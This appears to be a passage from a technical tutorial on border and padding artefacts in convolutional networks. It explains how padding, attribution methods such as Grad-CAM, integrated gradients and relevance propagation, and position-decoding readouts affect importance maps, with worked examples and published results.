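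ResNets and MobileNet, a small classifier designed for phones, halve the image five times. At 224, the standard size for ImageNet, the sizes in a ResNet are 224, 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, and the padding is uneven at every step. The first layer has a 7 by 7 kernel with three pixels of padding, so it still uses two of the three rows of zeros at the bottom. At 225 the sizes are 225, 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and the padding is even at every step. The padding in these networks is even for sizes of the form 32a + 1, such as 193, 225 or 257. VGG networks need a multiple of 32 because their pooling has no padding, so 224 works, and an odd size makes them drop a row and a column.

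This shifts the whole pattern of path counts. With a 256 by 256 input to ResNet-50, pixels towards the bottom and right have fewer paths than their counterparts at the top and left. With a 257 by 257 input, the pattern is symmetric. An importance map may therefore be dimmer at the bottom because the input is missing one row of pixels.

Training builds the same imbalance into the weights. In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues (2021) averaged the 3 by 3 patches entering each layer of ResNet-50 and compared them with the layer's average kernel. At 224 pixels, the average patches at or just before the stride-2 layers were lopsided because they contained too many zeros at the top and left. The average kernels of the stride-2 layers were lopsided in a similar way. Both became symmetric when the network was trained at 225 pixels. Repeating the comparison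 takes little compute, since a few hundred images give a good estimate of the average patch. It is useful to repeat because lopsided kernels can also come from the data, such as the vertical strokes in handwritten digits.

Accuracy also improved slightly in all five networks. Alsallakh and colleagues enlarged each training image to 225 pixels without adding any information, by adding one row and one column of a constant value on randomly chosen sides. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.65% to 76.01%, and MobileNet's from 68.19% to 68.80%. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 gained between 0.30 and 0.42 percentage points.

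It is less certain that the gain came from even padding. As a control, Alsallakh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 226 by 226 images and found no further improvement, which they took as evidence that size alone was not responsible. However, at 226 pixels a ResNet pads unevenly only in its first layer, which reduces 226 to 113, and its final feature maps are 8 by 8, as at 225, instead of 7 by 7. The control therefore cannot separate the effect of even padding from that of the larger final map. Circular padding provides better evidence. With it, ResNet-18 reached 70.28% at 224 pixels, compared with 69.93% with zero padding at 224 and 70.27% with zero padding at 225. The final map was still 7 by 7, so a larger map cannot explain this gain, but circular padding removes the zeros as well as the imbalance.

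In 2025, Alsallakh and colleagues still found lopsided kernels at stride-2 layers in ResNet-50. They showed four ways to reduce the imbalance, including training at 225 pixels and using partial convolution, which treats everything outside the image as missing and rescales each sum to compensate. They also retrained a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, with partial convolution. The share of pixels that kept their label when the image was mirrored rose from 91.42% to 93.61%, even though both versions were trained on randomly mirrored images. These are older architectures, and nobody seems to have published path-count maps or a 224/225 comparison for convolutional networks designed in 2025 or 2026.

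Feeding 225-pixel images to a network trained at 224 restores the missing zeros at the bottom, but the network may perform badly if its weights have adapted to their absence. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2023) report in *Mind the Pool* that networks overfit the input size, with significantly lower accuracy at some sizes than at others. This happens because the downsampling layers work better with certain sizes and skew the weights towards them.

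### Blank images

Path counts ignore the learned weights. Running the trained network on an image of zeros takes the weights into account while excluding the effect of image content. The experimenter averages the feature maps in each layer after the ReLU and looks for lines at the edges that grow inwards from one layer to the next. Alsallakh and colleagues had already noticed these lines in their traffic-light detector on real road scenes, and used this check to make them stand out. They recommend including normalisation layers in the run, because these can strengthen or weaken the lines.

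Averaging feature maps can hide a pattern that appears in only a few of them. In DeepLab-V3, a network for segmenting street scenes, most of the individual maps in one late layer were constant for an image of zeros, but several contained multiple lines, which also appeared with natural images. It therefore makes sense to check individual maps too, at least in layers where the average is not quite flat.

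Other simple images reveal other faults. A white or black image can produce a rim in the first layer, whereas an all-zero input does not, because it matches the padding. Testing symmetric padding requires random noise, because this padding keeps every constant image constant, so a flat result from one would not be evidence that artefacts are absent. Alsallakh and colleagues tested the traffic-light detector with symmetric padding by averaging over 30 noise images, and the maps were largely uniform. A single object on a plain background can reveal patterns that appear only when something in the image triggers them. In DeepLab-V3, one such object produced nine separate spots of activity, spaced by the layer's dilation factor.

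A line on a blank image may not affect the output, and the content of a real image may obscure it. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) addresses the second problem by using real images to compare the features a network computes with ordinary padding with those it computes when real image content fills the margin. The difference between the two feature distributions is the padding's contribution. This method needs photographs larger than the network's input, but it measures the pattern in conditions closer to normal use.

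### Random weights

Replacing the trained weights with random ones removes everything the network has learned but keeps the architecture. If the importance map still has a rim, the rim does not come from learned content. It may come from the path counts or the attribution method, and this check cannot distinguish the two.

For plain gradients, theory predicts how strong the surviving rim should be. Luo and colleagues show that if the weights are independent and average zero, the gradient also averages zero, but its variance follows the same path counts as a network whose weights are all one. A gradient's typical size is the square root of its variance, so the rim is milder than the path counts suggest. After three zero-padded layers, the typical gradient at the edge pixel of the seven-pixel row should be 69% (√(13/27)) of the centre's, instead of 48%. The proof is for linear networks and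 needs further independence assumptions to cover ReLUs. Luo and colleagues' simulated patterns only approximately matched the predicted shape.

A single random network can give a misleading pattern, since its kernels may happen to favour one side. Luo and colleagues averaged 20 runs for most of their measurements, and in one set with ReLUs they averaged over 100 runs with different weights and inputs. A method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values will reproduce a bright sky even with random weights, so the average should also cover many pictures or noise images. An image of zeros is often useless, because many networks start training with all biases at zero and would output only zeros for it.

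For the same reason, lines on a blank image may appear only after training even if the network has not learned to use position. Training may only have made the biases nonzero, which is enough for the padding to stand out. A rim that appears on ordinary importance maps only after training is more ambiguous. The network may have learned to use position, its kernels may have adapted to uneven padding, or useful evidence in the dataset may often lie near the edge. A test with random weights cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the rim's absence before training does not rule out the use of position.

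### Using the pattern as a reference

The expected pattern is most useful as a baseline for the border ratio. For a 7 by 7 input and three zero-padded 3 by 3 layers, the outermost ring has 32% of the paths and 49% of the area, a ratio of 0.65. If the attribution follows the square root of the path count, as gradients under random weights should, the ratio is 0.82. A measured ratio of 1 in this network would therefore mean more importance at the border than the architecture predicts, although it would look neutral without the baseline. For a real network, the average ratio over many random-weight runs is a better baseline than the path count, because it reflects the effects of the attribution method and the ReLUs. These runs must use the same image size as the measured map, since a baseline made at 225 pixels would lack the asymmetry of a 224-pixel map.

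The path count should start at the layer where the map is drawn. A class activation map usually uses the last convolutional layer. If only global average pooling follows, every cell has exactly one path to the pooled value, so unequal use by later layers cannot explain a border artefact in the map. Padding in earlier layers may still make the features weaker or stronger at the edge.

Dividing an importance map by the path count corrects it only if all routes matter equally, which stops being true once the weights differ. Suppose three layers have learned the kernel (0, 1, 0), which copies the row unchanged. The true gradient of the summed output is then 1 at every pixel. Dividing by the path counts 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 would make the end pixels look 2.1 times as important as the middle one. The shortcuts in residual networks copy features in much the same way.

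With the kernel (0, 0, 1), which shifts the leftmost pixel out of the frame, one layer has the gradient 0 1 1 1 1 1 1. Dividing by 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 leaves the left end at zero and makes the right end 50% brighter than the middle, so it adds a new artefact without removing the old one. Trained networks also combine positive and negative weights, so routes can cancel, and ReLUs block different routes for different images. Luo and colleagues found that the region with real influence on an output starts small in some randomly initialised networks and grows during training, so a fixed divisor cannot account for it.

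The network really does use border pixels unequally, and dividing the attribution map by the expected border pattern would hide this even if the pattern were exact. It is safer to leave the map unchanged and show the expected pattern beside it.

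## How each attribution method behaves at the border

The expected border pattern is a reference for the rim of an importance map, but the rim also depends on how each attribution method treats the padding. Two methods can therefore give opposite results at the rim for the same network and photograph. The examples below again use a row of seven pixels, zero padding and a kernel of three ones.

### Gradients

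Software computes a gradient map by working backwards from the score. Each output of a convolution passes its gradient back to the cells under the kernel, multiplied by each cell's weight. At the left end of the row, one of these cells is padding. The software calculates a gradient for it too, then discards it because the padding is not part of the image. With equal weights, the end output loses a third of its gradient. With a trained kernel, the fraction lost depends on how much of the weight lies in the outer column.

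Small feature maps lose the largest share of the gradient. With equal weights, one 3 by 3 layer discards 0.6% of it on a 224 by 224 map and 18% on a 7 by 7 map. Much of the dimming therefore happens in late layers, where each cell corresponds to many pixels, so the border looks more like a wide, gradual fade than a thin line.

Reflect padding preserves all of the gradient, because each padded cell copies a real pixel and passes its gradient back to that pixel. The three-layer path counts therefore total 189 with reflect padding, the full 27 for each of seven pixels, compared with 149 with zero padding.

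The gradient map is still correct for every real pixel. The discarded part of the gradient measures how much the score would change if the padding had a slightly different value. The experimenter can recover it by padding the image by hand, switching off the layer's own padding and taking the gradient with respect to the enlarged image. The same method works for the feature maps that enter a deeper layer.

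A gradient map can also have a bright rim that padding doesn't cause. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) trained a network without convolutions to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. When they scored each pixel by its squared gradient, pixels at the border received considerable importance, even though the images were empty there.

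Montavon and colleagues do not explain this rim. A likely reason is that the border pixels were black in nearly every training image. Training would then have changed all their weights by about the same amount and left their initial random differences in place. This cannot happen in convolutional layers, which share weights between positions, but it could happen in the dense layers at the end of a VGG network, which have separate weights for each position. Squaring the gradient also exaggerates any rim. An edge pixel with 48% of the centre's gradient has only 23% of the centre's squared gradient.

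### Gradient times input

This method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A padded cell has the value zero, so the product of its value and its gradient is also zero, and leaving it out of the map doesn't change the total attribution. In a ReLU network without biases, the products for the real pixels add up exactly to the score, even with zero padding.

The rim depends heavily on the colours at the edge of the picture. With the usual ImageNet scaling, a pixel of the average colour scores zero however much the network relies on it. A white pixel has values of about 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 in the three channels, so a product photographed on a white background can have a strong rim that disappears on the right shade of grey. A black pixel has strongly negative values in all three channels, so its scores have the opposite sign to the gradient.

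Other scalings move the zero. Kim and colleagues scaled CIFAR-10 images from −1 to 1, which makes a middle grey zero. Montavon and colleagues coded their digits from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, so that a dark grey was zero. Adding a constant to every pixel and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the map. (In a padded network, the margin must receive the same constant, or the outputs at the edge will change too.)

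Showing the plain gradient next to gradient × input helps explain a rim at the image border, because a rim that appears only in the product comes from the pixel values.

### Integrated gradients

With x′ for the baseline image, integrated gradients gives pixel i the score:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. The padding is zero in both cases, so it gets no score, but it can still affect the output. Its effect on the baseline output is part of f(x′), which the map leaves out, and the rest of its influence raises or lowers the scores of real pixels.

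The choice of baseline can remove a rim or create one. In the table, the input is the row 1 1 3 3 3 1 1, a bright object on a darker background, and the score is the sum of one layer's outputs. The outer ring in the border ratio is the two end pixels.

| Baseline value | Scores of the seven pixels | Total | Border ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 9 15 15 15 9 6 | 75 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 2 3 9 9 9 3 2 | 37 | 0.38 |
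| 1 | 0 0 6 6 6 0 0 | 18 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −4 −6 0 0 0 −6 −4 | −20 | 1.40 |

Every row uses the same network and picture. The path counts alone would give a ratio of 0.74, which none of the four baselines reproduces. The background disappears from the map with a baseline of 1, and the object disappears with a baseline of 3.

The noisy corner in Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment shows the same dependence in a trained network. They used the same noise patch for all the images, so it was constant, like padding. Integrated gradients still gave it a clearly nonzero score. If the baseline had contained the same patch, the score would have been zero by definition, with no change to the network.

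It helps to recompute the map with several baselines, such as black, white, the average colour and a blurred copy of the picture. A rim that changes sign or disappears depends on the baseline. The baseline output f(x′) is also worth checking, because padding stands out clearly against a uniform image.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Each relevance propagation rule distributes relevance in proportion to its own quantity q. In the table, x is the input's value, w is its weight, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weight's positive and negative parts. The lowest and highest possible pixel values are l = −2 and h = 2. All seven pixels have the value 1, and each of the seven outputs has a relevance of 1 to distribute.

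| Rule | q | q of a padded cell | Scores of the seven pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | x · w⁺ | 0 | 0.83 1.17 1 1 1 1.17 0.83 | 7.00 |
| zᴮ | x · w − l · w⁺ − h · w⁻ | 2 | 0.71 1.04 1 1 1 1.04 0.71 | 6.50 |
| w² | w² | 1 | 0.67 1 1 1 1 1 0.67 | 6.33 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 0.67 1 1 1 1 1 0.67 | 6.33 |

Montavon and colleagues use the z⁺ rule in the higher layers, where a ReLU has removed negative values, and the zᴮ or w² rule in the first layer, where pixels can be negative. Under the zᴮ rule, the leftmost output has one padded input with a q of 2 and two real inputs with a q of 3 each, so a quarter of its relevance goes to a cell outside the picture. Montavon and colleagues prove that these rules preserve total relevance, but the proof covers all of a layer's inputs, which here include the padding.

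Whether the padding receives a share of the relevance depends on the software. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows how to run relevance propagation with a layer's own forward and gradient routines. A program that does this for the zᴮ rule passes an image filled with l and another filled with h through the padded convolution, which surrounds both with zeros. The bounds of a padded cell are then zero, so its q is zero and the total stays at 7. If the program pads the image in a separate step and applies the bounds to the enlarged image, the padding receives its quarter. The flat rule is similarly ambiguous. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) defines it as dividing relevance evenly among all connected neurons in the layer below, so the programmer has to decide whether padded cells count.

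The conservation check detects this. Montavon and colleagues call a map conservative if the scores of its pixels add up to the network's output:

f(x) = Σₚ Rₚ

Montavon and colleagues plot the output against the sum of the scores for many images, and all the points should lie on the diagonal. For a padded network, it is best to also compare the totals just before and after the first layer, because relevance can disappear in other layers. In their version for large networks, for instance, positive biases absorb some of it. If setting q to zero for padded cells restores the total, the padding caused the shortfall.

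A map can conserve total relevance and still be wrong about the border. Montavon and colleagues point out that a map conserves the total even if it puts all the relevance on the first pixel. In an image, that pixel is a corner. The z⁺ rule in the table also conserves the total, but it dims the end pixels and brightens their neighbours because the padding's share at each end goes to the two real inputs.

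A different border error can arise before the propagation starts. Many programs first merge each batch normalisation layer, which rescales and shifts the features, into a neighbouring convolution. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this merge causes errors at the border if the normalisation comes before a zero-padded convolution. The original network shifts the real features but not the padding, so fewer shifted values enter the sums at the edge. In the paper's example, normalisation adds 1 to each cell of a 3 by 3 map, which is then padded by one cell and convolved with a 2 by 2 kernel of ones. The shift adds 4 to the sums in the middle, 2 at the sides and 1 in the corners.

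The merged layer therefore needs a separate bias for each output position. With a single bias of 4, the top-left output would be 5 instead of 2. Comparing the outputs of the merged and original networks, especially along the edges, reveals the mistake. Normalising after the convolution, which is the more common order, does not cause this problem.

### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues designed Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, in 2019 to remove noise from gradient maps. On the way back through each ReLU, it keeps a unit's gradient R only if the unit's activation a multiplied by R exceeds a threshold τ:

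R⁽ˡ⁾ = R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ if a⁽ˡ⁾ · R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold is a percentile of the products in that layer, the 98th in the paper's main visual comparisons. At the input, the method multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel values and keeps only the positive results.

Padding affects the attribution through the activations. If zero is an unusual value for a layer's input, the activations along the border can be very high, and so can their products with the gradient. A threshold at the 98th percentile keeps only 2% of the activations. The outermost ring of a 56 by 56 feature map holds 7% of the positions, so strong border activations could in principle make up that entire 2% and exclude the object. The map would then show a bright rim around a nearly empty interior. Such activations also occur in recent networks. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* reports padding artefacts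 in both its main subject and a 2025 model by Du and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, called the padding trick, sets the outermost ring of the gradient to zero before the gradient passes back through a convolution with same padding. The drawback is that the losses near the border accumulate when this is repeated at every layer. In the seven-pixel row, without the thresholds, the trick changes the gradient after three layers from 13 22 26 27 26 22 13 to 5 13 22 25 22 13 5, so the edge pixel falls from 48% of the centre's value to 20%.

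The published code always masks a ring one cell wide. This is too narrow for a 7 by 7 kernel, whose padding affects three rings. The code also masks the ring in any 1 by 1 convolution set to same padding, although such a layer adds no padding.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trick may make the scores of features next to the border faint. They did not find this to be a significant problem in their experiments, but most objects in ImageNet photographs lie away from the edge, so this is only mildly reassuring. The trick also makes their test with the noisy corner harder to interpret. RectGrad gave the patch very little attribution, which Kim and colleagues count in its favour, but if the trick was active, it would have lowered the score of anything in that corner, useful or not. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference image, did about as well as basic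 RectGrad without any such masking.

Users can run RectGrad with and without the trick. If a bright rim disappears with the trick, it probably came from border activations, though real evidence at the edge would fade too. The mean activation along each layer's border helps to distinguish the two causes, particularly if it stays high for unrelated images.

### Class activation maps

Grad-CAM scores each cell of the last feature maps as follows:

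ReLU(Σᵥ αᵥ · Bᵥ)

Here Bᵥ is the feature map of unit v, and the coefficient αᵥ is the gradient averaged over all its cells. Padding affects the result through the feature maps. In a zero-padded ResNet-18, Alsallakh and colleagues found that the border lines were strongest and most lopsided in the deep layers, which class activation maps are usually computed from.

Using one coefficient for a whole feature map causes a separate problem, because later layers may treat the cells differently. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) with a network that could not use the bottom of its input. They modified VGG-16 so that its final feature maps were 14 by 14 cells, then fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the first dense layer. The upper five rows still receive signals from well below them, so only the bottom 54 rows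 of pixels, 24% of the image, had no effect on the output. Trained on ImageNet, the network reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% without the zeroed weights.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images, each showing one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the unused strip. They made the first set by joining pieces of two photographs and the second with an image generator. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of the squared scores in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table shows the averages as percentages. The Opti-CAM row comes from their 2025 summary, which repeats the other results but does not test a newer network.

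| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A uniform map, which carries no information, would score 49.1, the square root of 24.1%, because these figures are not shares of the total importance. Grad-CAM put less importance in the strip than a uniform map would, but its scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on the joined photographs. EigenCAM did worse than a uniform map. It extracts only the dominant pattern in the feature maps and ignores how later layers use them.

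Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters and half its dense weights set to zero has a positive expected Grad-CAM score at any pixel whose surrounding patch is not black. The trained network is stronger evidence than this proof. In the proof, the coefficients are as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum averages zero, and the expected score is positive because the final ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The convolution in the proof has no padding, which confirms that this fault can occur without padding.

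The fault occurs only when later layers treat cells differently. In a ResNet, only global average pooling and one linear layer follow the last feature maps, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a map and the single coefficient is exact. The linear layer also has no separate weights for the bottom rows that could be zeroed. The figures therefore apply to VGG-like networks, or to maps from earlier layers of other networks.

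HiResCAM and the related method LayerCAM avoid the fault by multiplying each cell's activation by its own gradient. HiResCAM scores perfectly but has another limitation. The lower nine rows of cells have no gradient, so its map is blank from roughly pixel row 90 downwards, although the unused strip starts only at row 171. The network can use the pixels in between through the receptive fields of the upper cells, but HiResCAM places their importance higher up. A class activation map shows which cells mattered, but the evidence for a border cell may lie some distance inside the image, and the evidence for an inner cell may lie at the border.

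Enlarging the attribution map can create a rim at the image border. When a 7 by 7 grid is stretched to 224 by 224 pixels, the centres of the outermost cells lie 16 pixels from the edge. Bilinear enlargement blends neighbouring cells between their centres, but beyond the outermost centres it repeats the last value, so one strong corner cell produces a flat square of 16 by 16 pixels. The option to align corners moves the outermost centres to the edge of the image, so the same cell produces a narrower peak there. The original grid shows how many cells produced a rim that looks detailed.

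### Occlusion and random masking

Occlusion needs no gradients, but its patches can create a rim in the attribution map. If a square patch 32 pixels wide can overhang the image edge, a patch centred on a corner covers only 256 image pixels instead of 1,024, so the score will usually fall less.

Keeping every patch inside the image produces a different imbalance. If the patches move 16 pixels at a time, four patches cover each interior pixel, two cover each pixel near one side, and one covers each pixel near a corner. Adding up the scores for each pixel makes the corners a quarter as bright as they should be. Averaging the scores instead corrects this, although each corner's score still depends on a single patch.

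The fill colour also affects the map. A patch in the average ImageNet colour consists of zeros, like the padding in the first layer. It creates four new edges in the middle of the image. At the border it merges with the padding, so it creates only three edges along a side and two in a corner, but it also moves the apparent frame inwards. A black patch contrasts with both the padding and the picture. With either colour, the score may change because the covered image is unlike the training images. Kim and colleagues preferred tests that retrain the network after removing pixels because, without retraining, a fall in performance could come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar replacement value. Retraining is rarely practical for a single map, but repeating the map with two or three fill colours takes little compute.

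Random masking hides many random parts of the image and credits each visible pixel with the score that the network gives. With N masks M, a typical formula is:

Sₚ = (1 / Nm) · Σₖ f(x · Mₖ) · Mₖ(p)

Mₖ(p) is 1 if mask k leaves pixel p visible and 0 if it hides it, and m is the average visible share. Dividing by m is valid only if every pixel is visible equally often. Suppose each mask shows three neighbouring pixels of the seven-pixel row. The five possible positions show the pixels 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 times, the same counts as for valid convolution, so the map would be dimmer at the edges even if the network gave every input the same score.

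If the network is replaced with a function that always returns 1, the attribution map should be flat, so any rim at the image border comes from the masks. Dividing each pixel's sum by the number of masks that show the pixel removes this rim, but scores at the edge remain noisier because they are averages over fewer masks.

### Comparing methods

| Method | Rim to expect from the method | Quick check |
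|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Broad dim slope with zero padding | Pad by hand and read the gradient in the margin |
| Gradient times input | Strong on white or black edges, zero on the average colour | Show the plain gradient beside the product |
| Integrated gradients | Changes with the baseline colour | Repeat with several baselines |
| Relevance propagation | Dim edge, sometimes with a brighter band inside it | Compare the totals before and after the first layer |
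| RectGrad | Bright without the padding trick, faint with it | Run it both ways |
| Class activation maps | Flat blocks or bands, possibly over unused regions | Inspect the grid before enlargement and compare with HiResCAM |
| Occlusion | Dim where patches overhang or overlap less | Count the covered pixels and change the fill colour |
| Random masking | Dim where masks show pixels less often | Replace the network with a constant score |

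Agreement between methods does not confirm a result if the methods share the same fault. Seven of the eight class activation methods assigned importance to a strip that the network could not use, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Kim and colleagues left one version of relevance propagation, the ε rule, out of their numerical comparison because it is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Even methods that work very differently can fail in the same way. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and occlusion with the average colour all give a score of zero to a border of that colour, even if the network relies on it.

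## Testing whether position can be decoded from the features

A rim that remains after the checks on the architecture and the attribution method may appear because the network has learned to use position. The network can only do this if its features differ systematically across the image. Position decoding tests for such differences by training a small model, the readout, to predict each feature's position in the image from the frozen features.

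### Training a readout

Islam, Jia and Bruce introduced the usual procedure, PosENet, in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* They took two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, removed the final pooling and classification layers and froze the other weights. They resized the feature maps from five depths to 28 by 28 cells, stacked them and fed them to the readout. The readout is a single convolutional layer with a 3 by 3 kernel and no padding, and it produces one map, which they enlarged to the size of the image.

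The target map is the same for every image. The horizontal map rises steadily from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, while the Gaussian map is brightest in the centre and fades outwards. Islam, Jia and Bruce trained the readout on 10,533 photographs to minimise the squared difference between its output and the target, then tested it on photographs from another collection.

They used Spearman's rank correlation and the mean absolute error. Spearman's correlation compares the order of the predicted values with the order of the target values, so 1 means the orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. It ignores scale, so a prediction that runs only from 0.49 to 0.51 can still score 1. The mean absolute error detects this problem, because such a prediction does little better than guessing 0.5 everywhere, which gives an error of about 0.25 on the horizontal map.

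The table shows the rank correlations for the horizontal map. In the first row, the readout received the image instead of a network's features.

| Input to the readout | Photographs | Black | White | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| VGG16 features | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.591 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.973 |

On photographs, the mean absolute error was 0.251 for the image alone, 0.149 for VGG16 and 0.084 for ResNet-152. Islam, Jia and Bruce suggest that ResNet-152 may do better because it has different kernels or captures more of the image content. The readout also has more channels to combine with ResNet-152 (3,904) than with VGG16 (1,472).

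### Why the readout has no padding

Zero padding in the readout would mark the border, as in the seven-ones example, even if the features contained no position information. When Islam, Jia and Bruce gave the readout one ring of zeros and applied it to the image alone, its score rose from 0.012 to 0.274. With two rings the score was 0.397, slightly higher than that of an unpadded readout applied to VGG16 with the network's own padding removed.

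A readout without padding also has a weakness, because it uses the outermost cells less often than the others, and the effect of the network's padding is strongest there. A 1 by 1 kernel avoids both problems, because it needs no padding and uses every cell equally. With this kernel the VGG16 score was 0.542, which shows that single cells carry a good deal of position information. The score rose to 0.828 with a 7 by 7 kernel and to 0.830 with three 3 by 3 layers. None of these readouts scored above 0.06 when given only the image, so readout size alone does not explain the higher scores.

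### Why the test needs blank and noisy images

Photographers tend to keep the horizon level and put the subject in the middle, so a readout might infer position from a picture's content. The results for a vertical map show a trace of this. The readout without a network scored 0.131 on photographs, about ten times its score for the horizontal map, but 0 on black images.

This control probably understates the problem, because a readout that sees only a 3 by 3 patch of the image cannot recognise much. VGG16's features can distinguish sky from grass, so they give the readout far better clues. Black, white and noise images contain no such clues, yet both networks still scored well on them, so most of the position information cannot come from composition.

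Blank images may make the border stand out more than it does in ordinary use. Under the usual ImageNet scaling, black and white both differ sharply from the zero padding, and nothing else in the image obscures the difference. In photographs, Islam, Jia and Bruce found the largest errors over faces, people, a cat, an aeroplane and a vase, so content does interfere with the readout. Noise is a harder test because it removes the composition but still activates the features. VGG16's score fell to 0.591 on noise, while ResNet-152's barely changed.

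### Position information grows with depth

Islam, Jia and Bruce also trained a separate readout on each of VGG16's five blocks. The table's third column gives the share of cells that padding can affect by the end of each block, calculated from the layer sizes for a 224 by 224 input.

| Block | Channels | Cells that padding can affect | Horizontal map | Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4% | 0.101 | 0.241 |
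| 2 | 128 | 10% | 0.344 | 0.404 |
| 3 | 256 | 33% | 0.472 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 512 | 67% | 0.610 | 0.653 |
| 5 | 512 | 98% | 0.657 | 0.693 |

The number of channels may explain part of the rise, but the score still increases between the last two blocks, which both have 512. A natural explanation is that the padding affects more cells in deeper blocks. In the first block, nearly every cell is too far from the border for the padding to affect it, whereas in the last block only four of the 196 cells are.

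How well position can be decoded also depends on the network's training task. A VGG network trained for segmentation scored 0.982 on the horizontal map, and one trained to find the most eye-catching object scored 0.969, compared with 0.742 for the classifier. Both tasks require an output for each pixel, so it makes sense that these networks retain more information about location.

### Why removing the padding does not give zero

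After Islam, Jia and Bruce removed all the padding from the trained VGG16, the score for the horizontal map fell from 0.742 to 0.381. The drop is good evidence for their claim that zero padding supplies position information. However, an unpadded feature depends only on the part of the image in its receptive field, so the remaining 0.381 needs another explanation.

Besides padding, the most obvious source of position information is the content of the photographs. The training and test photographs come from collections designed for finding salient objects, which usually sit near the middle, so a cell with an object on its right is probably in the left half of the image. The readout alone cannot detect this in a 3 by 3 patch, but VGG16's deeper layers have receptive fields wide enough to do so. The score of 0.012 for the image alone is therefore too low a baseline for a deep network.

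Resizing may contribute too. Without padding, the outputs of VGG16's five blocks shrink to 220, 106, 47, 17 and 2 cells across. Stretching them to a common size misaligns features from different depths by an amount that varies across the image. *Position, Padding and Predictions* suggests that its own unpadded networks, which also use resizing, could extract position from such misalignment. A single linear readout could probably make less use of it than a network's later layers.

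Some of the 0.381 may also be due to chance, since Islam, Jia and Bruce don't report how much the score varied over repeated runs. In a later replication on five unpadded VGG-19 networks, the scores for the Gaussian map averaged 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.220.

Noise images would be more useful than a blank image for distinguishing these explanations, because they remove the composition of photographs but not the effects of resizing. Every layer of an unpadded network turns a constant image into a constant map, so the readout's output for a blank image would be constant regardless of its output for photographs. Islam, Jia and Bruce tested the unpadded network only on photographs.

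### Comparing kinds of padding

Removing padding from a trained network gives it inputs unlike those it was trained on, so it is fairer to train a separate network with each kind of padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) did this with VGG-5, a five-layer network, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The readout received only the last layer's features. The table gives the rank correlations on natural images.

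| Padding | Horizontal map | Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|
| Partial convolution | 0.424 | 0.604 |
| Zero | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Circular | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Replicate | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Reflect | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

The unpadded network's scores are a baseline because they reflect only what the photographs and resizing contribute. Networks with reflect or replicate padding score barely above this baseline on the horizontal map and slightly below it on the Gaussian map. The Gaussian baseline is high, perhaps because any feature that responds to a centred subject helps to predict a map that is bright in the centre. A Gaussian score of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that padding reveals position.

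Partial convolution scores highest even though it rescales each sum to compensate for missing pixels. The rescaling assumes that every weight contributes equally. For a kernel of three ones on a constant row, the end sums are 2 instead of 3, and multiplying them by 3/2 corrects them exactly. With the edge-detecting kernel (1, 0, −1), however, rescaling turns the earlier result of −1 0 0 0 0 0 1 into −1.5 0 0 0 0 0 1.5, so the border stands out more than before. *Position, Padding and Predictions* gives the same explanation in general terms, that partial convolution still pads with zeros and then brightens the result. The lead over zero padding is only 0.018, though, and may be due to chance.

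Circular padding reveals more about position than reflection padding does, and *Position, Padding and Predictions* conjectures that this is because it places pixels from opposite sides of the image next to each other. With circular padding, the row 3 5 8 gets an 8 on its left, so an edge detector finds a jump from 8 to 3. Reflection and replicate padding take their values from the same edge, so the jump is smaller or absent. If the conjecture is right, circular padding should reveal nothing on a blank image, where opposite sides match, and this would be easy to check.

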